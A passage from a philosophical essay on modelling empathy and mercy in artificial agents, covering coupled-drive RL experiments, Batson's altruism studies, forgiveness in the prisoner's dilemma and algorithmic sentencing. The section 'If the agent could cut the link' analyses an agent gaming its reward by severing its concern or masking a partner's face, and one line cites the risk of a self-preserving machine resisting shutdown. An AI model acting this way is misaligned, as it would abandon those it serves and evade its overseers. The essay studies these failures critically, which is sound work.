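A one-step simplification of the task shows how coupling changes the choice. Yoshida and Man assign a desirability of 0.95 to High and 0.05 to Low, and define the drive as the negative natural logarithm of desirability. The drive is therefore about 0.05 when an agent is High and 3.00 when it is Low.

Suppose the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. If the Possessor eats, it stays High and the Partner stays Low, so its coupled drive is

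0.05 + 3.00w.

If it passes the food, the Partner becomes High, but the Possessor has a 0.1 chance of dropping to Low. Its own expected drive is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00, or about 0.35, and its coupled drive is

0.35 + 0.05w.

Passing gives the lower figure when 2.95w is greater than about 0.295, or w is greater than 0.1. With w = 0.5, eating gives 1.55 and passing gives about 0.37, so the Possessor passes. The threshold equals the chance of dropping because the Possessor accepts a 10 per cent risk of the same hunger the Partner already has.

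The same method works for the other starting positions.

| Possessor | Partner | Coupled drive after eating | Expected coupled drive after passing | Passing is better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.05 + 3.00w | 0.35 + 0.05w | w > 0.1 |
| High | High | 0.05 + 0.35w | 0.35 + 0.05w | w > 1 |
| Low | Low | 0.05 + 3.00w | 3.00 + 0.05w | w > 1 |
| Low | High | 0.05 + 0.35w | 3.00 + 0.05w | w > 10 |

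At w = 0.5, the best policy is to pass food only when the Possessor is well fed and the Partner is hungry. The Possessor has to see the Partner's state to follow this policy, so it needs cognitive empathy to tell when help is useful, in addition to the motive to help that coupling provides.

This calculation covers only one step. In the full task, a hungry Partner stays hungry until it eats, and the agents also learn from later rewards, so 0.1 is not the experiment's threshold.

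### Reading another's condition

In these first tests the simulation gave the Possessor the Partner's exact energy level. Animals must judge each other's condition from faces, voices and movements. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an "expression", five numbers that a fixed network generated from its energy level. Both agents had the same network, much as members of one species show hunger or pain in similar ways.

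The Possessor had access to its own energy and expression, so it could train a second network, a decoder, to infer its energy from its expression. It then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression. A person might do something similar by learning how their own face feels when they are in pain and recognising the same grimace on someone else.

The researchers tested this in the food-sharing task and on a track with five positions. On the track, food lay at one end and the Partner was stuck at the other, so the Possessor had to fetch the food and carry it across. Energy was now continuous, with a set point of 0. It fell by 0.003 at each step and rose by 0.1 with each meal, and the run ended if either agent's energy went below −1 or above 1. The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived on the track over 20 trials, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

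| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, using the raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, using the decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, using the raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, using the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats falls below −1 after about 333 steps. Possessors with only cognitive empathy therefore barely helped their Partners, however well they could read them. Pairs with coupling and a trained decoder survived six to eight times as long. The best full condition did better on average than the affective one, but their intervals overlap, so the advantage is uncertain.

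Even with untrained decoders, coupled Possessors kept their Partners alive for over 1,000 steps on average. These decoders had random settings, so they could not have measured hunger accurately. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and suggest that it may be related to energy being continuous. Perhaps a random decoder's output still changed when the Partner ate, and the change happened to lower the Possessor's drive. If so, the Possessor was feeding its Partner to improve a number that had little to do with the Partner's welfare.

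### Opening up the mechanism

Because a learned network is hard to inspect, *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) rebuilds the comparison with a small hand-written controller that does not learn. The controller simulates how each possible sequence of actions would affect its own internal state and chooses the sequence with the best score. The partner's energy shortfall enters through the same kind of sum, with λ in place of w.

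In the one-step version, the actor starts with 0.55 units of energy and the partner with 0.20. The actor eats when λ is below about 0.91 and passes the food when λ is above it. Helping leaves the actor with less energy. Without coupling, the actor ends with 0.79 units and the partner with 0.19. At λ = 0.95, the actor ends with 0.54 and the partner with 0.44.

Sanyal then switched off the controller's coupling, and the helping stopped. It also stopped when he fed the coupling a wrong figure for the partner's energy. A sham operation that left the coupling intact made no difference. This is good evidence that the coupling causes the helping, because the planner and the available actions stayed the same throughout.

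In Yoshida and Man's earlier study, runs ended when the Partner died, which might have given the Possessor a reason to keep it alive. In Sanyal's version, the actor carries on after the partner's death, and the result still depends on coupling. But when λ is 0, the partner's state cannot affect his controller's choice, so the result for observation alone follows from the design. Sanyal acknowledges this and does not claim that his agent has empathy or altruism.

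### From vulnerability to care

In both studies the researchers built in the coupling by hand. Others hope that agents could come to care for one another without hand-built coupling. In 2019 Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed machines that have internal variables representing their own health and act to keep those variables in balance. *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), by Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues including Man and Damasio, took up the problem of artificial empathy. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable quotes Damasio's view that an empathic machine must plan "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

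Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that this attitude could grow out of vulnerability and mortality. An agent with a body is part of the world it acts in, so events can damage its senses, its limbs and its ability to choose. Unless it keeps acting, it drifts towards states it cannot recover from. To survive for long in an unpredictable world, it needs to keep a range of options available.

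Empowerment measures roughly how much control an agent's actions give it over a variety of future states. An agent whose four actions reliably lead to four different outcomes has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits over one step. A dead agent has zero empowerment because it can't affect what happens next.

Other agents can widen or narrow these options. A climbing partner who can still hold the rope makes more routes possible, so a climber has a practical reason to look after her. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an agent never fully controls even its own body. It may therefore come to treat a reliable partner as an extension of itself, and they expect it to care for that partner as a result.

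In one of Yoshida and Man's tasks, two agents roamed a field, and each occasionally had an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. A rescuer might later need rescuing, yet the agents learned to help only when the researchers coupled their drives, so being vulnerable and needing each other was not enough. But these agents were also very short-sighted. They discounted rewards by 1 per cent per step, so a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one, and each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps. The experiment therefore did not test Christov-Moore and colleagues' claim, which is about agents that plan much further ahead.

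They also cite a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its freedom of movement so that a pet could move about more. The agent had no explicit instruction to help, but it did so only when its programmers included the pet's states among those it represented. Choosing whose states to include has much the same effect as choosing w.

A deeper difficulty is that this reason to help someone lasts only while that person is useful. The climber has it only while her partner can hold the rope. A dying patient in a hospice will never widen anyone's options, yet people see caring for such patients as one of the clearest cases of compassion. Christov-Moore and colleagues may hope that an agent that has extended its sense of self will go on caring anyway, but they do not show why a well-informed agent would not shrink it again. They acknowledge another risk, that a machine with a drive to preserve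 itself might resist being shut down.

### Whose distress the helper relieves

Thomas Hobbes once gave money to a beggar and, when asked why, said that the gift relieved both the beggar's distress and his own distress at seeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* take the story from the seventeenth-century biographer John Aubrey. A coupled agent seems designed to act on the second motive, since its reward is a fall in its own drive and feeding its partner is a means to that.

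The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades testing whether empathy leads people to help for the other person's sake or only to relieve their own distress. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) defends the hypothesis that empathic emotion produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the other person. An ultimate goal is something a person wants for its own sake. If someone wants a friend's pain to stop only so that they can stop feeling bad about it, their ultimate goal is their own comfort.

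Batson gave people an easier way to feel better than helping, which was to leave. If people help to relieve their own distress, they should help less when they can leave, but leaving does not satisfy a wish for the other person's suffering to end.

He and his colleagues tried this in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), in which 44 female students watched a woman appear to receive electric shocks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes the first of its two experiments. The woman, "Elaine", was an actor on a recording, but the students believed they were watching her live. She said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students could leave at once if they refused, while others would have to watch eight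 more trials. The researchers varied the students' empathy by showing some a questionnaire suggesting that Elaine shared their values and others one suggesting that she did not.

Students with little empathy were less willing to help when they could easily leave. Those with more empathy tended to help whether or not they could easily leave. Batson's group found the same pattern in other experiments, with one exception. When the researchers said that the shocks would be clearly painful, even people with high empathy helped less if they could escape. That fits an altruistic motive that a strong fear of pain can outweigh.

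Leaving the room may not bring relief, however. A woman who left her own mother in distress would keep thinking about her, so helping might still be the easiest way to feel better. Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009) tested this possibility in *Altruism or psychological escape?* by varying how easily people expected to put the victim out of their minds. People with more empathy still helped more, even when they expected to forget.

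In another experiment, Batson's group asked students to spend time with a lonely first-year student called Janet. Students who had been asked to imagine Janet's feelings offered more help, even when they believed nobody would ever know if they refused, so fear of disapproval does not explain their generosity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still considers the case for altruism unfinished. Some students may have helped because they believed God was watching or wanted to follow a norm, rather than from an ultimate desire for Janet's good.

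Some human helping seems to depend on how bad the helper feels. In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022) gave 45 adults a fake painkiller that made them less sensitive to pain. These adults put less physical effort into reducing another person's pain than 45 others did, and the unpleasantness they felt at that person's pain statistically accounted for the difference. The study did not reproduce an earlier finding that such placebos lower empathy across the group, so it is uncertain whether reduced unpleasantness explains the drop in helping. Even if it does, people who felt less may have seen less need for help, which is compatible with either motive.

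### If the agent could cut the link

Neither Yoshida and Man nor Sanyal gave their agents a way to escape the coupling, but the one-step figures imply that a simple reward learner would take one. Suppose the Possessor is High, the Partner is Low and w = 0.5, and a new action, "cut", permanently sets w to 0. Passing the food gives the Possessor an expected coupled drive of 0.37. Cutting the link gives it an expected drive of 0.35, even though it risks hunger by using a step in which it could have eaten. From then on, the Possessor can eat at every step and keep its drive at 0.05 while the Partner starves.

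The result does not depend on these particular numbers. The Partner's drive can add to the Possessor's total but can never reduce it, so removing the link always lowers the total. An agent that learns only from drops in its own drive will learn to cut the link if it ever tries this. It might also cover the Partner's face, or paint a smile on it, if that lowered the drive its decoder estimated.

Suppose a loving parent of a sick child has two pills. One would cure the child, but the parent would never hear of the cure and would stay just as worried. The other would end the parent's worry but leave the child ill. The parent would choose the cure, unlike the simple coupled agent, which would choose the pill that ends the worry.

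A defender can repair the agent by making it judge plans with its present value of w, applied to the Partner's predicted condition, rather than by its own predicted drive after the cut. Cutting the link and eating would then score 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.55, much worse than 0.37 for passing, so the agent would keep the link. It would count the Partner's hunger as bad even in a future where that hunger no longer affected its drive, so self-relief could not explain its choice.

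This repair brings the model much closer to concern. The agent still uses feedback control, but it now tries to regulate the Partner's actual condition as well as its own. It must also predict how the Partner will fare when the agent isn't observing it, so it needs cognitive empathy. If those predictions are good enough, the agent's choices no longer support the self-relief objection. A critic can still ask whether the agent cares or only calculates, but that question concerns the identity claim, which the self-relief objection alone does not settle.

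In Yoshida and Man's design, coupling affects the reward, which a network uses while it is learning. If the researchers stopped the learning and then set w to 0, the trained network should keep passing food out of habit. In Sanyal's controller, by contrast, helping stops as soon as the coupling does, because the planner uses it for every choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal about people, that some helping is a habit formed by earlier rewards, with no ultimate desire behind it, selfish or otherwise.

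Reward can also create a real desire for someone else's good. A child whose parents praised her for sharing may come to want her friends to have enough, and may still want it when nobody praises her. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz call this "non-classical" altruism, because the desire is for another person's welfare although a selfish mechanism produced it. So we can't tell what the coupled agent wants now from its history of self-relief. A better test is to let it cut the link and see what it does.

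### Treating the other as oneself

Damasio's phrase "occurring to itself" raises a different objection. If an agent helps because it counts its partner as part of itself, it is looking after itself. A woman who saves for her own old age is prudent, not generous. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues argued in 1997 that people help those with whom they feel oneness, and that empathy contributes little. They measured oneness by asking people to choose between pairs of overlapping circles and to say how far they would use the word "we".

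Batson's group ran new experiments, which they thought avoided flaws in Cialdini's, and found that empathy did affect helping. The measures of oneness are also weak evidence that helping is selfish. A man who picks two heavily overlapping circles to describe his marriage still knows that he and his wife are separate people, and which of them is in pain.

The simple affective agent has less of this knowledge. It senses its own energy but not its Partner's, and its reward combines the two drives in a single number, so it fed the Partner when the Partner was already full. *Empathy and the Evolution of Compassion* (Deane-Drummond, 2017) discusses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view that empathy includes awareness that the other person is separate from oneself. On this view, feeling another's pain as if it were one's own is only emotional contagion. Batson similarly distinguishes empathy, which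 includes feeling warm and compassionate towards someone, from personal distress, which includes feeling upset and alarmed oneself. The coupled drive fits personal distress better, because it has no separate quantity for warmth towards the other.

The full condition is therefore the right starting point for the building claim. The agent needs to give weight to the other's state without losing track of whose state it is.

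### Who chooses the weight

Yoshida and Man set w at 0.5, but nothing in the agents' own regulation requires that value. At w = 0 an agent is indifferent to its partner. At w = 1 it gives both drives equal weight, and above 1 it puts its partner first. As with the target m in the anger equation, the moral judgement lies largely in choosing w. The question of what gives such settings their authority applies to stable patterns in general.

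Explaining why people have the weights they do does not show that the weights are fair. A defender might say that evolution set them and learning adjusts them, but evolution and learning could also explain why parents love one child more than another, and the less-loved child could still complain of unfairness.

No single weight would be right in every situation either. In the one-step example, a well-fed Possessor feeds its hungry Partner once w exceeds 0.1. Sanyal's actor needs a weight of about 0.91 in his one-step task, yet in his longer corridor task it helps at 0.25 when moving and staying alive use little energy. An agent with a weight of 0.5 would therefore help in that corridor but not in his one-step task. When Sanyal raised the energy use in the corridor, there was too little time or food for a rescue at any weight he tried, up to 1.

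A large weight can also do harm. If an agent applies w = 0.5 to every hungry creature it can see, one hundred of them add 150 to its drive, while its own hunger adds 3. A nurse who responded to a full ward in this way would soon be too exhausted to help anyone. *In praise of empathic AI* reports that people tire of empathising and tend to avoid it, especially with strangers. Avoiding it is sometimes callous, but sometimes it keeps a carer able to work. Telling the two apart takes practical wisdom, which a fixed w cannot provide.

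### Partial, mistaken and cruel empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues that empathy is a bad guide to moral decisions because people feel more of it for those who are attractive or who resemble them, and because it is insensitive to how many people need help. The first objection can be stated exactly using a coupled agent's weights. If the Possessor has a weight of 0.5 for a friend and 0.05 for a stranger, then in the one-step example it feeds the hungry friend, whose weight is above the threshold of 0.1. It doesn't feed the equally hungry stranger, whose weight is too low for it to accept a 10 per cent risk of hunger. Batson relied on this bias in his experiments when he raised the students' empathy for Elaine by making her seem similar to them.

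The equation responds better to the number of sufferers than people do in Bloom's account. Its sum grows with every additional sufferer, so ten strangers at 0.05 each count for as much as one friend at 0.5. If Bloom is right about human empathy, a sum describes it badly, and the modelling claim needs a different formula. Someone building a machine might prefer the sum because it differs from human empathy in this way.

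Equal weights would remove the partiality but would also make a father feed a stranger's child as readily as his own. Deane-Drummond replies to Bloom that no one who defends empathy wants people to rely on it alone. In her view, people use practical wisdom to work out what compassion requires in a given situation, and empathy is not worthless just because some people feel too much or too little. This is a good defence of empathy as part of a virtue, but it also implies that coupling alone is not the virtue and that setting the weights takes wisdom.

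An empathetic agent can also misread how another is feeling. Yoshida and Man's decoder works because both agents turn energy into expressions in exactly the same way. But people express pain differently, so someone who winces at every small pain may see a stoical patient's calm face and conclude that she is comfortable. Even a perfect reading may be a poor guide to what is good for someone. An alcoholic's craving is a real drive, and an agent that shared it would feel relief when it fetched him a drink.

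Cognitive empathy is useful to cruel people too. Nussbaum observes that people can read their enemies' intentions to manipulate them, and that a torturer may be well aware of the victim's suffering. Crable makes a similar point about sociopaths, who learn to respond to other people's emotions without sharing them and can go on doing harm. These cases fit the experiments, in which agents that could see hunger did nothing about it.

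The equation can also describe cruelty, which goes further than indifference, if w is negative. If w is −0.5, for example, the Partner's hunger lowers the Possessor's drive. In a task that let the Possessor take the Partner's food, it would have a motive to do so, and with better cognitive empathy, it could better tell when taking the food would hurt most. It would regulate itself just as well as a kind agent, with the same feedback and learning rule.

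In Nussbaum's account, a compassionate person judges that someone's trouble is serious, that the sufferer did not deserve it, and that the sufferer matters to her own goals. In the model, D(partner) roughly measures how serious the trouble is, and w roughly measures how much the partner matters. To match Nussbaum's account, the equation would also need a term for whether the trouble is deserved. Without one, a prisoner serving a just sentence and a man in prison by mistake would move the agent equally.

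## Mercy as a strategy that pays and as leniency that is not owed

Game theorists have shown that leniency towards wrongdoers can pay even among players who care only about their own scores. Their usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The standard payoffs are:

- T = 5 for defecting while the other cooperates
- R = 3 for each player when both cooperate
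- P = 1 for each player when both defect
- S = 0 for cooperating while the other defects

In a single game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. When the same two players play repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's last move, so a player can do better by cooperating.

### How one mistake starts a feud

In the repeated game, a player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose Ann and Bob both use it, and in round 2 Ann means to cooperate but defects by accident.

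| Round | Ann | Bob | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

From then on they take turns punishing each other for the last punishment, and each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. Only another mistake can break the pattern, and it may leave both defecting. If mistakes continue, however rarely, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible combinations of moves, and the average falls to 2.25.

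Generous tit-for-tat ends such feuds by cooperating after a defection with probability q. A higher q ends feuds sooner but makes defection more tempting. A generous player reacts only to the partner's last move, so a partner who wants to exploit it has two patterns to consider.

The first is to defect once and then cooperate. The defection gains T − R = 2. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, and retaliation lowers the partner's payoff by R − S = 3. The defection therefore brings no net gain on average if 2 ≤ 3(1 − q), or q ≤ 1/3.

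The second is to defect every time, which earns 5 when the generous player forgives and 1 when it does not, or 1 + 4q on average. This is no better than steady cooperation if 1 + 4q ≤ 3, or q ≤ 1/2. The highest safe rate of forgiveness is the smaller of the two limits:

q = min(1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)) = min(1/3, 1/2) = 1/3.

At that rate, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before somebody forgives.

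The formula allows more forgiveness when retaliation hurts more. If S were −1, for example, the safe rate would rise to 1/2. A merciful person might also hold back because a punishment hurts more, but the generous player can do so only because a harsher punishment still deters when it is used less often.

### When forgiveness spreads

Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a version of the game in which players take turns, as neighbours do when they exchange favours. On each turn, a player can give up 1 point so that the other gains b points. The researchers compared all 26 strategies that a machine with one or two internal states can follow. In their main test, each player had 100 turns per match and made mistakes on 5 per cent of them.

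A mistake does more damage to tit-for-tat players here, because both then defect until another mistake interrupts them. A strategy called Forgiver punishes a defection once and then cooperates again, even if the other player defected a second time. If Ann and Bob both use Forgiver and Ann defects by accident, Bob defects once in reply, Ann then does the same, and after that both cooperate. With b = 3, two Forgivers scored 174.8 each, while two tit-for-tat players scored 104.5 each.

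The researchers then simulated evolution from 10,000 random mixtures of the 26 strategies. Strategies that scored above average became more common. The table shows the final populations. "Grim" cooperates until the other player defects, then always defects.

| Benefit (b) | All defect | Grim | Mixture led by Forgiver | Mixture led by a Forgiver that starts by defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 52% | 33% | under 1% |
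| 3 | 5% | 18% | 77% | 0% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 93% | 3% |

The benefit matters because Forgiver helps even a constant defector on every second turn. Without mistakes, the defector averages b/2 and two Forgivers average b − 1, so the Forgivers do better only if b is greater than 2. Mistakes raise this threshold. With a cost c and an error rate ε, Zagorsky and colleagues show that defectors cannot invade if

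b/c > (2 + ε − ε²)/(1 − 2ε).

The benefit must be about 2.3 times the cost when 5 per cent of moves go wrong, and 3.6 times when 20 per cent do.

Forgivers also need enough other forgiving players around them. At b = 3, a Forgiver scores −12.7 against Grim, while two Grim players score 28.1 each against each other, so the first player to forgive in a Grim population gains nothing by it in this model. The published scores imply that in a population of only these two strategies, Forgiver spreads only if it starts with more than about 64 per cent of the players.

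Dal Bó and Pujals (2018), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, prove more generally that no unforgiving strategy has a uniformly large basin of attraction in the game where both players move at once. A strategy has such a basin if it can repel invasions up to some fixed size, whatever mixture of strategies invades, when players are patient and mistakes are rare. Two Grim players will eventually make a mistake and then defect for ever. If they are patient enough, their score depends almost entirely on what happens after that mistake, so forgiving players outscore them.

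They also prove that a forgiving strategy called win-stay-lose-shift has a uniformly large basin when mistakes are rare enough and the payoffs are suitable. It repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. After an accidental defection, two players using it both defect once and then return to cooperation. Someone who defects once against this strategy earns T and then P before cooperation resumes, which is more than continued cooperation earns if T + P is greater than 2R. With the standard payoffs, both sides equal 6, so defecting once earns the same as cooperating.

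"Uniformly large" means that the basin does not shrink to nothing, so it may cover only a minority of starting points. Dal Bó and Pujals also note that experiments have found little evidence of people using win-stay-lose-shift. The strategy also exploits anyone who always cooperates, because once it defects by accident, it earns 5 and keeps defecting.

The proof assumes patient players, and generous tit-for-tat shows why patience matters. If players have only a probability δ of meeting again after each round, the threat of retaliation is a weaker deterrent, and the first limit becomes q ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ). With a 90 per cent chance of meeting again, the highest safe rate of forgiveness falls from 1/3 to about 0.26. It reaches zero when that chance is two-thirds, and below that even certain retaliation cannot deter a defection.

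### Accidents, equals and enemies

These strategies differ from mercy in several ways. Ann's first defection was an accident, so if Bob let it pass, he would only be treating her fairly. Courts have also confused fairness with mercy. For centuries, the English law of murder did not distinguish deliberate from accidental killing, and the Crown used its power of mercy to correct this injustice by sparing people who had killed by accident. Generous players also forgive deliberate defectors, but only because they cannot tell them from careless ones.

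Ann and Bob are also equals who can punish each other. By contrast, the Roman philosopher Seneca, in *De Clementia* (*On Mercy*, around AD 55), defined mercy partly as "the leniency of a superior towards an inferior in fixing punishment" (translation quoted in *Thursday Virtue*, Branemrys, 2013). *Mercy* (Tasioulas, 2003) quotes another of his descriptions, in which mercy "remits something of a deserved and due punishment". Seneca expected readers to protest that no virtue gives people less than they are due.

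Seneca wrote the book for his pupil Nero, the young Roman emperor, and part of its argument is strategic. According to *Punishing Cruelly* (Barrozo, 2007), he told Nero that his subjects' love and respect were a ruler's greatest protection, and that mercy would win them. An emperor who spared his enemies for this reason would be acting much like a generous player, or like the armies in Ney's account that spare prisoners because they may meet again. He would also have a reason to stop sparing them once he felt safe. Nero went on to kill real and imagined rivals until a coup drove him from power in 68.

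### How leniency can be good if punishment is deserved

The protest Seneca expected became a problem in theology. Anselm, a medieval theologian, asked how God could be perfectly just and yet give eternal life to people who deserve eternal death. Thomas Aquinas replied that sins are ultimately offences against God, so God can dismiss them without injustice. Similarly, a creditor who cancels a poor man's debt gives up a right of her own. But a criminal judge cannot cancel a sentence this way, because the crime was not against her and she has a duty to punish it.

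The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy turned the problem into a secular paradox. If mercy tempers justice, it sometimes departs from it. Such departures are unjust, and injustice is a vice, so mercy seems to be a vice. *The Morality of Mercy* argues that people who believe justice requires deserved punishment contradict themselves if they also defend suspending it. Immanuel Kant thought that a ruler who pardoned criminals usually did the greatest injustice.

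Some philosophers avoid the paradox by treating mercy as equity, which means correcting a general rule when it gives an unjust result in a particular case. A law that fixes the same penalty for every theft may be too harsh for a woman who stole bread to feed a child. Reducing her penalty would give her what she deserves, so it would not conflict with justice. The philosopher Peter Geach objected that this is "mere justice". Equity can also increase a punishment, when a rule is too lenient for an unusually cruel crime, whereas mercy can only reduce one.

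Others conclude that mercy is an illusion. In eighteenth-century England, every form of theft was a capital offence, but the authorities spared many of those convicted. The historian Douglas Hay argued that these reprieves kept a brutal system from provoking revolt and made the ruling class look humane. If Hay is right, a legal system can regulate itself by sparing people, even if the authorities care about none of them. But as Tasioulas replies, the reprieves could only have impressed people who already believed that real mercy was good.

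Tasioulas accepts that justice and mercy are separate values that can conflict. He defines mercy as a form of charity towards wrongdoers that justifies punishing them less than they deserve. On this view, a merciful sentence still takes account of justice, because the judge must first work out what the offender deserves. The objection that a lighter sentence is unjust need not be decisive, because the full sentence may be just and still somewhat cruel.

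He describes four grounds for mercy:

1. The offender had a terrible upbringing that made it hard to develop a decent character.
2. The offender has a decent character but committed the crime under extreme pressure.
3. The offender is already suffering some grave misfortune, which the full punishment would make much worse.
4. The offender has sincerely repented, reformed and tried to make amends.

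The English case of Duffy illustrates mercy as leniency that is not owed. A woman whose husband had violently abused her killed him after he had gone to bed. The court rejected her defence of provocation, but the jury recommended mercy. The authorities commuted her death sentence to life imprisonment and released her in less than three years.

In Tasioulas's analysis, a judge should consider an offender's history of abuse twice. First, it reduces what the offender deserves, because killing to escape abuse is less blameworthy than killing for money. The judge may then also feel compassion for a decent person whom terrible circumstances led into a serious wrong. If the usual sentence is 20 years, for example, the judge might reduce it to 12 as a matter of justice and then to 5 as an act of mercy, out of compassion.

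Martha Nussbaum, whose account of compassion also includes desert, thinks a merciful judge considers the social, natural and family circumstances that partly extenuate a crime. Tasioulas objects that this covers only the first two grounds. A cancer diagnosis after a robbery does not extenuate the robbery, but it may be a reason for mercy.

In *The Intrusion of Mercy*, Duff illustrates mercy with a man who goes to confront a friend for betraying his trust and learns at the door that the friend's wife has just died. He drops his complaint. The friend's guilt is unchanged, and it would be crass to treat the death as part of his punishment, but it would be inhuman to demand that he think about the betrayal now. Duff believes that punishment, like the man's complaint, is meant to make an offender attend to a wrong, so a judge can have a similar reason to hold back.

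Duff and Tasioulas disagree about whether this reason belongs to the criminal law. Tasioulas thinks mercy is one of the values that should guide punishment from the start, so the designers of a sentencing program could include it among the program's aims. Duff regards mercy as an intrusion from outside the criminal law, so a merciful judge goes beyond her legal role. He also rejects repentance as a ground for mercy. If Duff is right, a program that pursued only the aims of criminal law would leave mercy out.

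### A prisoner whom the judge will never meet again

Tasioulas imagines a father who breaks a law requiring smoke detectors and then loses his whole family in a fire they would probably have survived with detectors. Suppose he deserves two years in prison. Suppose also that his judge retires tomorrow and will never see him again, that nobody will hear about the sentence, and that the father will never break the law again, whatever sentence he gets.

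Generous tit-for-tat gives the judge no reason to shorten the father's sentence, because its case for forgiveness depends on the benefits of future cooperation, and there will be none here. Yet the father seems an especially good candidate for mercy. If anything, the lack of any benefit to the judge makes it clearer that a lighter sentence would be for the father's sake.

A defender of the strategic account can answer that the judge's compassion exists because forgiveness usually benefited those who forgave. People in small groups kept meeting one another and could rarely be sure that a meeting was the last. A general readiness to forgive may have served them better than calculating each time, and their descendants may still feel it when it brings no benefit. This plausibly explains where mercy came from, and it helps the building claim by suggesting how a process that rewards only success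 could produce merciful agents. But the judge is now responding to the father's grief, which T, R, P and S do not represent, so the explanation does not describe what she is doing.

A formal model could still include concern for others that brings the agent no future benefit. An agent that gave enough weight to another's welfare, like the coupled agents that fed their partners, would have a reason to spare someone it would never meet again. But like those agents, it would ignore what the other deserved, so it would also have a reason to spare an unrepentant torturer.

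### Two kinds of mercy for two kinds of program

Dagan and Baron try to fit mercy into algorithmic sentencing in *The Compassionate Computer Algorithms, Sentencing, and Mercy* (2023). They distinguish justice mercy, which keeps a punishment proportionate, from pure mercy, which departs from justice and is unpredictable. They think a deductive algorithm, which applies rules written in advance, can handle justice mercy when it only requires calculating proportion. Pure mercy would mostly need an inductive algorithm, which learns patterns from past decisions.

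A simple deductive rule might be

s = d − kh,

where s is the sentence in months, d is the deserved sentence, h is the extra hardship that prison would cause this offender on a scale from 0 to 10, and k is the number of months to remit for each point of hardship. If d = 24 and k = 2, an ordinary offender with h = 0 serves the full 24 months. An offender with h = 5 serves 14.

Whether this rule computes mercy or justice depends on what people deserve. If they deserve a certain amount of suffering, someone who suffers more each month deserves fewer months, and the rule computes justice. If they deserve a sentence that matches their wrong, as Tasioulas holds, an illness that begins after the crime leaves d at 24, and the same subtraction is mercy. So a machine's ability to compute a reduction does not show that the reduction was owed.

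Someone has to choose the rule's k, which sets a fixed rate of exchange between justice and compassion. Tasioulas thinks the two are sometimes incommensurable, meaning that neither the merciful nor the just sentence is better and they are not equally good either. A program can still choose in such cases, but using k would make it look as if there were one correct answer when there isn't.

Pure mercy raises a different problem for a program that learns from past decisions. Suppose a court's records contain 100 cases that look the same, and judges showed mercy in 30 of them. A program that predicts the most common decision will refuse mercy in all 100. A program that predicts the average sentence will give every offender a small reduction, whereas the judges gave 30 offenders a large one. A third program could match the judges' rate by choosing 30 offenders at random.

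Random choice suits generous tit-for-tat, where the chance of retaliation deters partners from defecting and it doesn't matter which defections go unpunished. It does matter in court, because a merciful judge has a reason for sparing a particular person. The 30 may have shown remorse in ways the records left out. Some of the decisions may also have had nothing to do with the offenders. Some judges are harsher than others, and the same judge may be harsher after her football team loses. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such unwanted variation "noise" (Tasioulas, 2024, *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*). Researchers cannot use sentencing statistics to separate noise from mercy unless the records contain the judges' real reasons.

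Sentencing records also don't show how much of a reduction was deserved and how much was mercy. The woman in the earlier example served 5 years instead of the usual 20. A program trained only on those two figures could not learn that 8 years of the 15-year reduction were justice and 7 were mercy. It might predict future sentences well and still treat a deserved reduction as a favour. To learn the difference, it would need judges to record what each offender deserved before deciding whether to be merciful.

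### Whether the judge must be open to judgement

Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, has described a common view of artificial intelligence as "fixed and remorseless, an infernal machine". One fear behind this view is that such a machine would not respond to pleas for mercy. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that the fear is justified because mercy cannot be automated, even in principle.

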